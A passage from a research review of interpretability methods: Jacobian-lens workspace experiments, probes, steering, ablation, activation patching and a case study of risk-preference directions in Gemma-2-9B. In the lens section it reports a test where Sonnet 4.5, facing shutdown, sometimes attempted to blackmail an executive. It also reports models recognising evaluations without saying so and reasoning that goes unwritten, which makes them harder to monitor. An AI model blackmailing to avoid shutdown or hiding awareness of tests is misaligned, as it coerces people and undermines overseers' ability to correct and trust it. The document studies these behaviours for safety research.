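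The "spider" vector might change the answer only because it contains a trace of "8". If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". The animal swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls its number of legs.

Models can also put a concept into the J-space when told to. Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" was the top word in the lens at several layers. When it had to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared. Control was imperfect, since telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than not mentioning it did. In a separate test of 40 concepts, when a model was told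 not to think about a concept, that concept was nearly always among the top five words in the lens at some point.

### Information used without being reported

The most important experiments for anyone who studies models by questioning them are those in which the model used information outside the J-space. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also noticed a French sentence inserted into the text, although the J-space now represented the whole passage as French. The pattern held across eight passages.

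In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length, and it broke its own lines in the right place. It must have tracked the number of characters somehow, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions in the prompt. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke lines. Eleven passages gave similar results.

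A question can therefore change the processing it is meant to measure. The line length entered the J-space only when the task required the model to state it or compute with it. Forced choices, ratings and questionnaires also require a model to state or compute something. A behaviourally elicited representation may therefore describe what a model works out in response to a question but miss information that guides it at other times. This is one possible reason why, in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, preferences that predicted choices didn't affect the quality of a model's essays, although the lens experiments didn't test this.

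A broader intervention also affected some tasks much more than others. The researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest range of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Writing out the steps apparently makes the model rely less on the J-space.

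The lens can also show something like an unexpressed objection. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer themselves, giving the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" appeared in the lens right after this option, far more strongly than after a preferred option or a factual error. In 88 per cent of cases the model still went on to argue for the option it had been given, so someone who read only the answer would infer the opposite preference.

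### How far the account holds

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and a concept with no suitable token may not appear at all. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate. Some lists make no sense to a human reader, including almost all of those from the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues can't say in advance which tasks will use the J-space, and they don't claim that monitoring it would catch every harmful plan.

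Some of these problems come from the mathematics. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian is accurate only for small changes around one hidden state. The lens, however, applies an average of many Jacobians to any hidden state. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that unimportant positions add noise to this average, and that using only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the strongest effects improves the readings considerably. A concept that the lens fails to show may therefore still be in the model's workspace. In the line-length experiment, the model might have kept its count in a reportable form that the lens can't read. This is less likely because numbers appeared later, and swapping them changed the spoken answer but not the line breaks.

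Anthropic asked an outside researcher to assess the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer accepts that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. The reviewer's team reproduced the central findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with important exceptions. Swaps had only a weak effect on what the model reported. Experiments on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes or because the model was less capable.

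On two-step questions in Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This weakens the evidence for two separate steps in that model. The reviewer suspects the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related vectors, so that swapping one partly swaps the other. Informal replications elsewhere reproduced most of the main findings in Gemma-2-9B, the base of the model used in the gambling study, but an attempt on GPT-2 failed.

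*J-space, open models* reports further experiments, most of which Elie had an AI agent run and write up. The experiments showed similar groups of layers in open models, but the effect of a nudge on the output faded steadily with distance in the text, even in the middle layers. This doesn't fit a workspace that holds a thought unchanged over a long text. A transformer may not need such a workspace, since its attention heads can retrieve information from earlier positions.

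The reviewer is more sceptical of experiments in which the model writes a long response after an intervention. In one of these, Sonnet 4.5 discovered that it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. In 71 per cent of runs it wrote that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180. The researchers then removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional". After that, the model mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had helped to prevent the blackmail. But removing these vectors also makes the model less likely to write the words, and what it has already written influences what it does next. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of an unspoken belief from the effect of the model's own text.

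### Reasoning that models do not write down

Many current models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can treat this as additional behaviour, and it may show steps that the answer leaves out. However, it is becoming a less complete record of the model's reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has become more concerned about thinking that models do not verbalise. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

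In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated activations into text and found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to recognise an evaluation without mentioning it. If a model answers differently when it recognises a test, a utility scale fitted to its answers may describe only how it behaves in tests, and asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

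## What evidence would show that an activation produces the behaviour?

Suppose a linear probe can use Gemma-2-9B's hidden states to predict how attractive the model finds each gamble. The probe's direction may produce the model's choices. But the probe may instead have fitted noise, picked up the percentages in the prompt, or picked up a by-product that later layers don't use.

To separate these possibilities, researchers can do the following, in rough order of strength:

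1. test the probe on new items
2. compare it with a baseline that sees only the text
3. check whether its score follows the model's judgement when the item stays the same
4. steer along the direction
5. remove the direction
6. patch it between matched runs
7. trace which components write it and which read it
8. use it to predict behaviour in new tasks

The order is only rough, because a careful ablation can tell us more than a careless patch.

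### Reading the activations

A probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, so it can fit a few hundred gambles perfectly even with shuffled scores. Testing the probe on gambles it wasn't fitted to rules out this kind of chance success. The test is still weak if the held-out gambles lie among the fitted ones, because neighbouring gambles have similar percentages and heights on the map. Holding out a whole region of the triangle makes the test stronger.

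A probe's success on new items may still come from the wording of the prompt. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe on its activations had some success in predicting whether the reviews were positive. The probe could do this because a random network's activations carry information about its input. Researchers should therefore run the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network, and also compare the original probe with a model that gets only the text. For gambles, this model could be a regression on the three percentages and their squares.

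Beating these baselines rules out the simplest ways of getting the answer from the prompt. But the network computes its hidden states from the prompt, so a sufficiently flexible text-only model could match any probe.

A more informative test keeps the gamble the same and changes how the model judges it. For example, the prompt could tell the model to advise a cautious pensioner or a bold speculator. If the probe's score for a gamble rises when the model becomes more willing to choose it, the score doesn't depend only on the percentages. It could still depend on the word "bold", so the test also needs instructions that change the wording without changing the choices. Rerunning the same prompt doesn't help, because only the random draw changes.

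### Steering and ablation

All of this evidence is correlational. Barez and colleagues describe steering along a probe's direction as a causal test of the probe. The effect has to be larger than that of other vectors of the same size, because adding any large enough vector disturbs a network. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the events in a model's stories. A single random direction shifted the outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, and the effect of the probe's direction differed from that of the random one by 18 to 34 points at these strengths.

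*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors with three stricter controls in 109 settings: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed the model just as much on unrelated prompts. The steering vectors had a mean effect of 0.124 in the intended direction, and all three controls had almost none.

A random direction can be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with function vectors, each of which makes a model carry out a particular word task. In Llama, the vector for the right task had an effect of 0.824, while four other directions of the same length had effects of 0.085 or less. In Qwen, the vector for the right task had an effect of 0.544 and a random direction had an effect of 0.175, but three structured comparison directions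 had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. With only the random control, the effect in Qwen would have looked specific to the task.

Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to change the answer (sufficiency), while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction (necessity). To ablate a direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces the hidden state h with h − (h·v)v, which sets the component along v to zero. Setting it to its average over many prompts is usually safer, because zero may be an unusual value. If the direction encodes a gamble's attractiveness, ablating it should make the model's choices depend much less on which gamble it would normally prefer. The model should still be able to report the percentages correctly. If it can't, the ablation may simply have damaged the model.

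An ablation can also have no effect even though the network normally uses the direction. Suppose two attention heads both add a signal that gamble A is better, and a later layer needs only one of these signals. The choice then changes only if researchers remove both heads. Some backup components become active only after another component fails, which is called the hydra effect. To look for backups, researchers can record which later components change after an ablation, then remove those as well or hold them at the values they had before the ablation.

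Even when a direction is both sufficient and necessary, it may not mediate the choice. Adding the direction might make the model more willing to take risks, and removing it might disrupt the model's choices, even though the differences between gambles normally affect the answer by another route. To show mediation, researchers have to change the gamble and show that this change affects the choice through the direction.

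### Patching between matched runs

Activation patching can test whether an activation produces the behaviour. It uses two prompts that differ only in the property of interest. For example, gamble A might offer a 30 per cent chance of 100 dollars in the target prompt and a 60 per cent chance in the source prompt, with gamble B the same in both. The researcher runs the model on the source prompt, records a hidden state, and inserts it at the same place in the target run. To patch only one direction, v, the researcher replaces the target state's component along v with the source state's and leaves the rest of the target state unchanged.

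With invented numbers, suppose the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B" is 2.0 in the source run, −1.0 in the target run and 1.4 in the target run after patching. The patch has restored this share of the difference:

(1.4 − (−1.0)) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8

So the patch restored 80 per cent. If "A" and "B" are the only likely answers, it raised the probability of "A" from 27 per cent in the target run to 80 per cent, compared with 88 per cent in the source run.

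The reverse experiment gives the model the source prompt but holds the activation's component along the direction at its value from the target run. If the logit difference falls from 2.0 to about −0.4, most of the effect of the better odds passes through the direction. If it stays near 2.0, the percentages affect the answer by another route. The two experiments needn't give the same share of the effect, because the network is nonlinear.

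A patch can restore a high share for trivial reasons. Patching the entire hidden state after the last layer, at the final token, always restores 100 per cent, because the answer depends on nothing else. Patching the percentage itself before the first layer is equivalent to editing the prompt. At layers in between, a patch might carry the letter "A" instead of the value of a gamble. To check this, the researcher can list the gambles in the opposite order in the source prompt, so that the improved gamble is "B", and patch its value into gamble A in the target run. The model should then move towards "A" if the patch carries a value, and towards "B" if it carries a letter.

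### What writes the variable, and what reads it

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) presents a more complete case. It studies how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced the mechanism. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it into the answer.

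Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream, just after layer 8, most strongly shifts the reading heads' attention from one name to the other. They then patched along that direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. This removed 111.5 per cent of the model's average preference for the correct name, slightly reversing it. The effect is unlikely to be an accident of the patch, because they derived the direction from the components that read the signal. Tracing can still miss parallel routes, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that circuits found on one set of prompts often fail to generalise.

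Researchers can test whether they have described a direction's content correctly by using it to predict behaviour in new tasks. If the direction encodes how attractive a gamble is, it should also predict the price the model would pay for the gamble and the advice it would give a friend, and the same interventions should change both. A direction that works only in its original task may encode something narrower, as Kocielnik and colleagues' directions for card and balloon gambles seem to. If the new task shares a cue with the old one, such as the answer letters, the direction could predict behaviour in both tasks because of that cue. The model may still use a direction in the original task even if it fails to predict behaviour in a new one.

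### Swapping a variable in an algorithm and in the network

Patching becomes a stricter test if researchers specify the algorithm they think the network follows. For gambles A and B, the algorithm might compute a value for each and choose the gamble with the higher value. In this framework, called causal abstraction, researchers align each high-level variable, such as the value of A, with a separate part of the network. They then perform an interchange intervention. They swap the variable's value between two prompts in the algorithm, and swap the activations of the aligned part between the same prompts in the network.

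| Prompt | Value of A | Value of B | Algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40 | 50 | B |
| Source | 70 | 90 | B |
| Base, with the value of A from the source | 70 | 50 | A |

The algorithm chooses B on both original prompts but A after the swap. If the network also switches to "A", the swap can't have worked by copying the source run's answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. This agreement doesn't by itself locate a variable (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026), so researchers also have to assign each variable its own part of the network.

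That part can be a set of directions instead of a set of neurons. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, learns a rotation R of the hidden state so that a few of the rotated coordinates carry the variable. The new hidden state is

ĥ = Rᵀ[(I − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

where I is the identity matrix and D selects the coordinates assigned to the variable. Training adjusts R, while the network's weights stay fixed, until the network agrees with the algorithm as often as possible. Researchers then measure the accuracy on new pairs of prompts.

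### Why the alignment has to be simple

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if the rotation is replaced by an arbitrary invertible function. They proved that, under mild assumptions, some such function then perfectly aligns any network with any algorithm for the same task. The assumptions are that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text
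- different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer
- at every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order
- the network solves the task

Each hidden state identifies its input, so a flexible enough function can recognise which prompts the swapped parts came from and convert the mixture into a hidden state that leads to the algorithm's answer. The function then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. With such a function, we could show equally well that Gemma compares the values of gambles and that it only compares percentages.

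Alignments of this kind succeeded even with networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with random weights on sentences like the one about Mary and John. A non-linear alignment between these models and an algorithm with one internal variable, for the order of the names, reached 100 per cent accuracy. In another task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to detect when the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. The most complex alignments exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights. With rotations, accuracy on the trained network dropped in the third layer, which would suggest that the relevant information is easier to manipulate in earlier layers. This difference between layers disappeared with non-linear alignments.

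The theorem shows that a perfect alignment exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. Testing on items with new content, such as unseen names, therefore gives some protection against alignments that fit only the training data.

An alignment gives stronger evidence if it is restricted to linear functions. On the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a complex alignment was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, even before the model had learned anything, while the accuracy of a linear alignment rose roughly as the model learned the task. The architecture is another reason for the restriction. Attention heads and MLP blocks start by multiplying the rescaled residual stream by a matrix, so information along a direction is immediately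 available to them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained language model representing a variable non-linearly, although some variables need several dimensions.

The case for using only linear alignments is not conclusive. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have non-linear representations, so researchers who look only for linear ones may miss others. Linear alignments also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they may have partly learned the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but say they cannot formally justify this. It seems sensible to choose the type of alignment in advance, test it on a random network, and fit rival algorithms just as thoroughly, because two incompatible algorithms can both reach high accuracy.

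### Interventions that create the effect they measure

Even a single direction can be misleading. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit does the copying, since the output ignores the first unit and the second, which could affect the output, is always zero.

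Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The direction therefore appears to carry the number. But the difference between the runs along this direction comes from the first unit, which normally has no effect on the output, and the patch turns it into activity in the second unit, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion that relies on a dormant pathway.

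They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They used distributed alignment search to look for the order of the names in the layer-8 MLP and in the residual stream after it.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
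| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the direction in the MLP had a substantial effect, although patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the part of it that does not affect the output was removed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction usually includes some of this variation. They calculate that in the toy network, the unit that does the copying would lose 80 per cent of its effect if we removed the ignored part. But removing that part also shortens the vector, and if we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and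 colleagues do, the patch recovers its full effect. The same is true of the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in a network with only one output.

Wu and colleagues have a better objection to the GPT-2 result, which they interpret as a failed search because the patch in the MLP changed at most 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 per cent right. Makelov and colleagues had already answered that several components contribute to the same signal, so one that accounts for nearly half of a preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Either way, the result doesn't show that this MLP normally carries the order of the names. Comparing a direction with the whole component is an easy way to notice the problem.

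Later work treats dormant pathways as part of a wider problem, that interventions can produce hidden states the network never produces by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods shift hidden states in this way: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. A shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. But they also constructed a small network in which one hidden unit is silent for every natural input. Adding the average difference makes this network classify both "B" inputs as "A", as intended, but one of them changes class only because the silent unit switches on. The same shift can also be harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

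Grant and colleagues recommend measuring these shifts and testing interventions in several contexts. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures the Mahalanobis distance between a patched activation and the mean of natural ones, which adjusts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. By default, it flags distances above 2. That threshold is too strict for a whole hidden state, since with 3,584 dimensions even natural activations would typically lie about √3584, or 60, from the mean. Researchers should instead set the threshold using natural activations from other prompts.

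Steering vectors can also work on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) tested vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that didn't. Vectors were more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations were well separated along the vector. When the directions varied more, steering had less effect and moved more prompts the wrong way. Braun argues that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

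*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Braun's result, because Braun divided the separation by the spread of the activations, while the other study used the size of the difference. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly, so successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction for a behaviour.

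According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), some of the unreliability comes from a component that makes up only 1 to 5 per cent of a vector's squared length. Steering along this component alone reversed the intended behaviour in 53 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the condition. An average effect can hide such reversals, so researchers should also report on how many prompts steering had the opposite effect.

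### The case for more behavioural testing

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile to establish that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. One of their examples is the difference between believing a statement and accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent. Both states guide what a person says, and a probe for one might detect the other, but acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence.

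Friedman and Duede therefore want research to start from behaviour in many kinds of conversation. They cite neuroscientists who found how electric fish filter signals from prey only after observing how the fish hunt. They also ask for severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. If a model favours risk only when it answers "A" or "B" to questions about three percentages, tests in other settings should reveal this.

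This is a strong argument against relying on one probe or one type of prompt. But it doesn't show that behaviour is better evidence about mechanisms, because several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. An interchange intervention can be a more severe test, since two algorithms that make the same choices can give different answers after a swap. Friedman and Duede accept that mechanistic work is worth pursuing and that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. Researchers can also combine the two approaches. To distinguish belief from acceptance, for example, they could vary the stakes and the evidence and check how the internal state changes.

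### An experiment on gambles

Zhu and colleagues fitted Gemma's activations to the map of its choices and used the fit to steer the model. A fuller experiment would test whether the network computes a value for each gamble and then compares the values. The main alternative is that it compares the percentages directly, for example by choosing the gamble with the larger chance of $100 unless that gamble's chance of nothing is much higher.

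The researchers would first fit the map from logit differences, presenting every pair of gambles in both orders. They would continue only if separate halves of the data gave similar maps. They would then fit a probe to the hidden states at the end of the first gamble's description. Because the model reads from left to right, any value found there can't depend on the second gamble. The researchers would choose the layer and direction using one part of the triangle, test them on another, and not change them afterwards.

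The baselines would be a regression on the percentages, the same probe on shuffled scores, and the same probe on copies of the network with random weights. Twenty random copies are enough for a basic significance test, because if the probe does better on the real network than on every copy, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The gambles should include pairs with equal expected value where the model prefers one option. For example, a certain 50 dollars and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing are both worth 50 dollars on average. If the model prefers the certain payment, that payment has to score higher along the direction.

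To intervene, the researchers would mostly swap values between real gambles instead of adding arbitrary amounts, which keeps each value within its normal range. They would still have to check that the combined hidden state is not unusual. They would use random directions as controls, along with the directions for expected value, the chance of 100 dollars, and the letter "A".

| Test | Expected if the model uses the value | Evidence against |
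|---|---|---|
| Put a cautious or bold instruction before the gambles | The value shifts along with the choices | The choices shift but the value depends only on the percentages |
| Swap the first gamble's value | The choice follows the new value, whichever letter the gamble has | The choice stays the same, or moves towards one letter |
| Swap values where the two algorithms predict different answers | The answers match the comparison of values | The answers match the comparison of percentages |
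| Change the gamble but hold its value fixed | Most of the effect on the choice disappears | The full effect remains, with no sign of a backup |
| Set the value to its average | Choices depend less on the gamble, and the model still reports the percentages correctly | Choices are unaffected, or the model also misreports the percentages |
| Ask for a price or for advice in words | The same direction predicts and changes the answers | The direction works only for answers of "A" or "B" |

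The researchers would also trace which attention heads write the value and which read it when the model answers. If blocking the connection between them did not change the model's choices, the proposed route would be wrong.

A negative result means little if the procedure would have missed a real variable. To check this, the researchers could first ask the model which gamble gives the higher chance of winning 100 dollars. The model has to use that chance to answer correctly, so the procedure should be able to find it. If the procedure finds that chance but no value for attractiveness, the negative result is more informative.

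One failed swap would refute only the claim about that direction at that layer and token, because the network might compute the value later, for instance while it processes the second gamble. There would be strong evidence against the wider hypothesis if the tests were repeated across layers and tokens, and comparing the percentages always predicted the answers after a swap better than comparing the values did.

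## Can risk preferences measured from choices be found in activations?

Zhu and colleagues completed the early steps of such an experiment. They mapped Gemma's choices, fitted a direction to the map at each layer, and showed that adding this direction changes the model's answers. They call the method self-alignment because the map and the activations come from the same model.

### From a map to a direction

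To draw the map, the researchers smoothed Gemma's 3,000 choices into a density over the triangle. They compared the map by eye with two theories of human choice, and it resembled neither. In expected utility theory, the lines that join equally attractive gambles are straight and parallel. In cumulative prospect theory, where people give too much weight to small probabilities, the lines fan out.

To record activations, Zhu and colleagues showed Gemma one gamble at a time and asked it to say in a single word how much the gamble appealed to it. They then used Lasso regression to predict each gamble's height on the map from its hidden state h. Lasso chooses a constant b and weights w that minimise

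(average squared error of w·h + b) + λ Σ|wᵢ|

The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. The researchers set λ to 10 and scaled the fitted weights to length 1, which gave one steering direction per layer.

Because the different prompt contains no answer letters, the regression can't simply pick up whether the model was about to write "A" or "B". But the activations were recorded while the model judged one gamble, not while it chose between two. The paper also doesn't report how well the regression predicted gambles it wasn't fitted to, or whether it did better than a regression on the three percentages.

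The experiment on open and settled losses shows why that second comparison matters. Walsh and Barkett found that the model wagered 84 Swiss francs more on prompts one standard deviation further along their direction. After they controlled for the prompts' topic, amounts and other features, the difference fell to 5 francs and could easily have been chance.

Zhu and colleagues built two other directions for comparison. For the first, they asked Gemma the highest price it would pay for each gamble, which economists call a certainty equivalent, and fitted the same activations to the coarser map this gave. For the second, they recorded activations for 20 words such as "danger" and "gamble" and 19 words such as "safety" and "guarantee", and subtracted one average from the other. We can call these the price direction and the word direction, and the original the choice direction.

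### Effects on choices

The researchers tested the directions on four questions from research on people. One is a choice between an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 dollars and a certain 3,000 dollars. Another is a choice between a 5 per cent chance of 100 dollars and a certain 5 dollars. The other two are the same choices with losses instead of gains. The researchers multiplied each direction by values between −900 and 900, added it at every token position, and recorded the probability of the risky option. They scored each layer by the difference in this probability between the two extreme multipliers, averaged over the four questions.

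At layer 39, where the price and choice directions worked best, positive multiples of them made Gemma more likely to gamble, and negative multiples made it less likely. The word direction had little effect even at layer 41, where it worked best. The map covered only gains of up to 100 dollars, so these results are some evidence that the effect extends to losses and larger sums.

However, the model has 42 layers, so a direction added at layer 39 passes through only two or three more before the model scores its answer. In the test prompt printed in the paper, the gamble is option A and the certain payment is option B, and the paper doesn't mention testing the reverse order. If the gamble was always option A, any direction that raises the score of "A" would make the model look more risk-seeking. Adding a vector with a length as large as 900 could raise that score by accident. The price and choice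 directions are fairly similar in late layers, so both could have this effect. Swapping the two options would show whether the directions favour the gamble or just the letter "A", and adding random directions of the same length would show how large such accidental effects usually are.

It is also unclear why adding this direction makes the model take more risks. Gambles are high on the map when the model prefers them, either because they are safe or because they pay more on average. If the direction encodes attractiveness, adding it at every token should make both options more attractive and barely change the choice between them. The observed shift towards gambling therefore needs a further explanation, such as a general willingness to gamble that is correlated with attractiveness in the activations.

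The paper's results probably also overstate the typical effect, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same four questions. They repeated the test on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, but it chose the risky option every time and no direction changed that, so the result for choices comes from one model and four questions.

### Effects on ratings and text

Gemma also rated 150 events, such as bungee jumping or trusting a stranger with personal information, from 1 (not risky) to 7 (extremely risky). For these ratings, the best layers were 2 for the word direction, 28 for the price direction and 8 for the choice direction. Zhu and colleagues compared the directions in pairs, and the table shows which one in each pair changed the ratings more as intended, with the t statistic for the difference.

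| Model and sign of steering | Choice or price | Choice or word | Price or word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, positive | Choice, 2.4 | Choice, 89.0 | Price, 38.9 |
| 9B, negative | Choice, 16.1 | Choice, 11.4 | Word, 16.7 |
| 2B, positive | Choice, 55.6 | Choice, 35.4 | Word, 27.2 |
| 2B, negative | Choice, 100.0 | Choice, 11.5 | Word, 89.2 |

The choice direction performed better in every comparison, although its smallest advantage reaches the reported significance level of 0.01 only in a one-sided test. The price direction performed worse than the word direction in three of four cases. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that both behavioural methods consistently outperformed the word lists. If fitting activations to behaviour made a direction effective, the price direction should have outperformed the word direction too.

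The t statistics measure how consistent a difference was across the 150 events. Because the study used one direction per method at each layer, they don't show whether another run of 3,000 choices or another list of words would give the same ranking.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that ratings are easier to steer in early layers because perception comes before decision, as it does in people. The price direction is an exception, since it worked best on ratings at layer 28. The layer where an intervention has the largest effect also needn't be the layer where the model normally performs the relevant computation. And because each layer has its own direction, the vector that worked best on ratings (layer 8) differed from the one that worked best on choices (layer 39).

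The researchers steered Gemma's final layer while it completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam". The completions more often included phrases such as "slightly risky" and "a minor offense" when they added positive multiples of the choice direction, and included "wrong" and "never right" when the multiples were negative. The researchers present this as a change in how risky the events seem to the model.

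Some of the examples suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the price direction may shift the model between strong and mild wording, whatever the opinion. Negative steering was supposed to make the model more cautious. The model did call cheating "absolutely wrong", but it also called riding a motorcycle "absolutely amazing". With positive steering, it called stealing cable television "slightly unethical" and riding the motorcycle "rewarding but risky". This would make sense if the activations came from the end of the prompt about appeal, because the final layer's hidden state there determines a single word that expresses how strongly the gamble appeals.

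*Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness* describes training a Gemma 3 model to make risky choices through a change at a single layer. The learned steering vector closely resembled the model's output vectors for words such as "safe" and "risky".

### How a regression can find the wrong direction

The price and choice directions come from the same activations and are meant to capture the same preference, but their weights are negatively correlated near the input and positively correlated in later layers. The correlations were −0.63, 0.04, 0.48 and 0.64 at layers 1, 10, 25 and 41. Zhu and colleagues interpret this trend as growing agreement in how the directions influence behaviour. However, regression weights are a poor guide to influence when the coordinates of the hidden state are correlated with each other.

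A hidden state with two coordinates shows the problem. Suppose that h₂ is exactly twice h₁ for every gamble, that a gamble's height on the map equals h₁, and that later layers read only h₁. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) both predict height perfectly, but lasso's penalty is λ for the first pair and λ/2 for the second. Lasso therefore chooses the second, shrinking the 0.5 slightly to reduce the penalty further. Scaling these weights to length 1 gives the steering direction (0, 1). Adding any multiple of it changes only h₂, which later layers don't read, so the model's answers stay the same even though the probe is almost perfect and the model does use attractiveness, through h₁.

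Other methods would do better in this case. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, would give weights of about (0.2, 0.4). If h₁ averages 3 for preferred gambles and 1 for the others, the difference between the two groups' average activations is (2, 4). Scaled to length 1, both vectors become (0.45, 0.89), so adding 10 units along this direction raises h₁ by 4.5 and changes the answers. If the coordinates were rescaled to have equal variance before fitting the Lasso, its penalty would no longer favour h₂, but it would not favour h₁ either.

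Successful steering rules out this failure, because it shows that later layers respond to at least some component of the direction. But that component may not be the one that carries attractiveness. Suppose the regression also gives a weight of 0.01 to a third coordinate that makes the model favour the letter "A". Steering with a multiplier of 900 then shifts that coordinate by 9 units, which could change every answer even if the coordinate hardly varies between gambles.

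The appendices don't contain the tests that could distinguish these cases. Zhu and colleagues didn't steer with random directions, remove the choice direction, or hold it fixed while they changed the gamble. Their only control that doesn't come from behaviour is the word direction, which they computed by subtraction from isolated words instead of by regression from descriptions of gambles. The word lists also put "loss" with risk and "gain" with safety, which mixes risk with bad outcomes. A closer control would apply the same regression to the same activations but predict expected value, or heights shuffled among the gambles. If those directions steered choices equally well, the map of Gemma's preferences would have added nothing to the steering.

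### Directions built from a model's own bets

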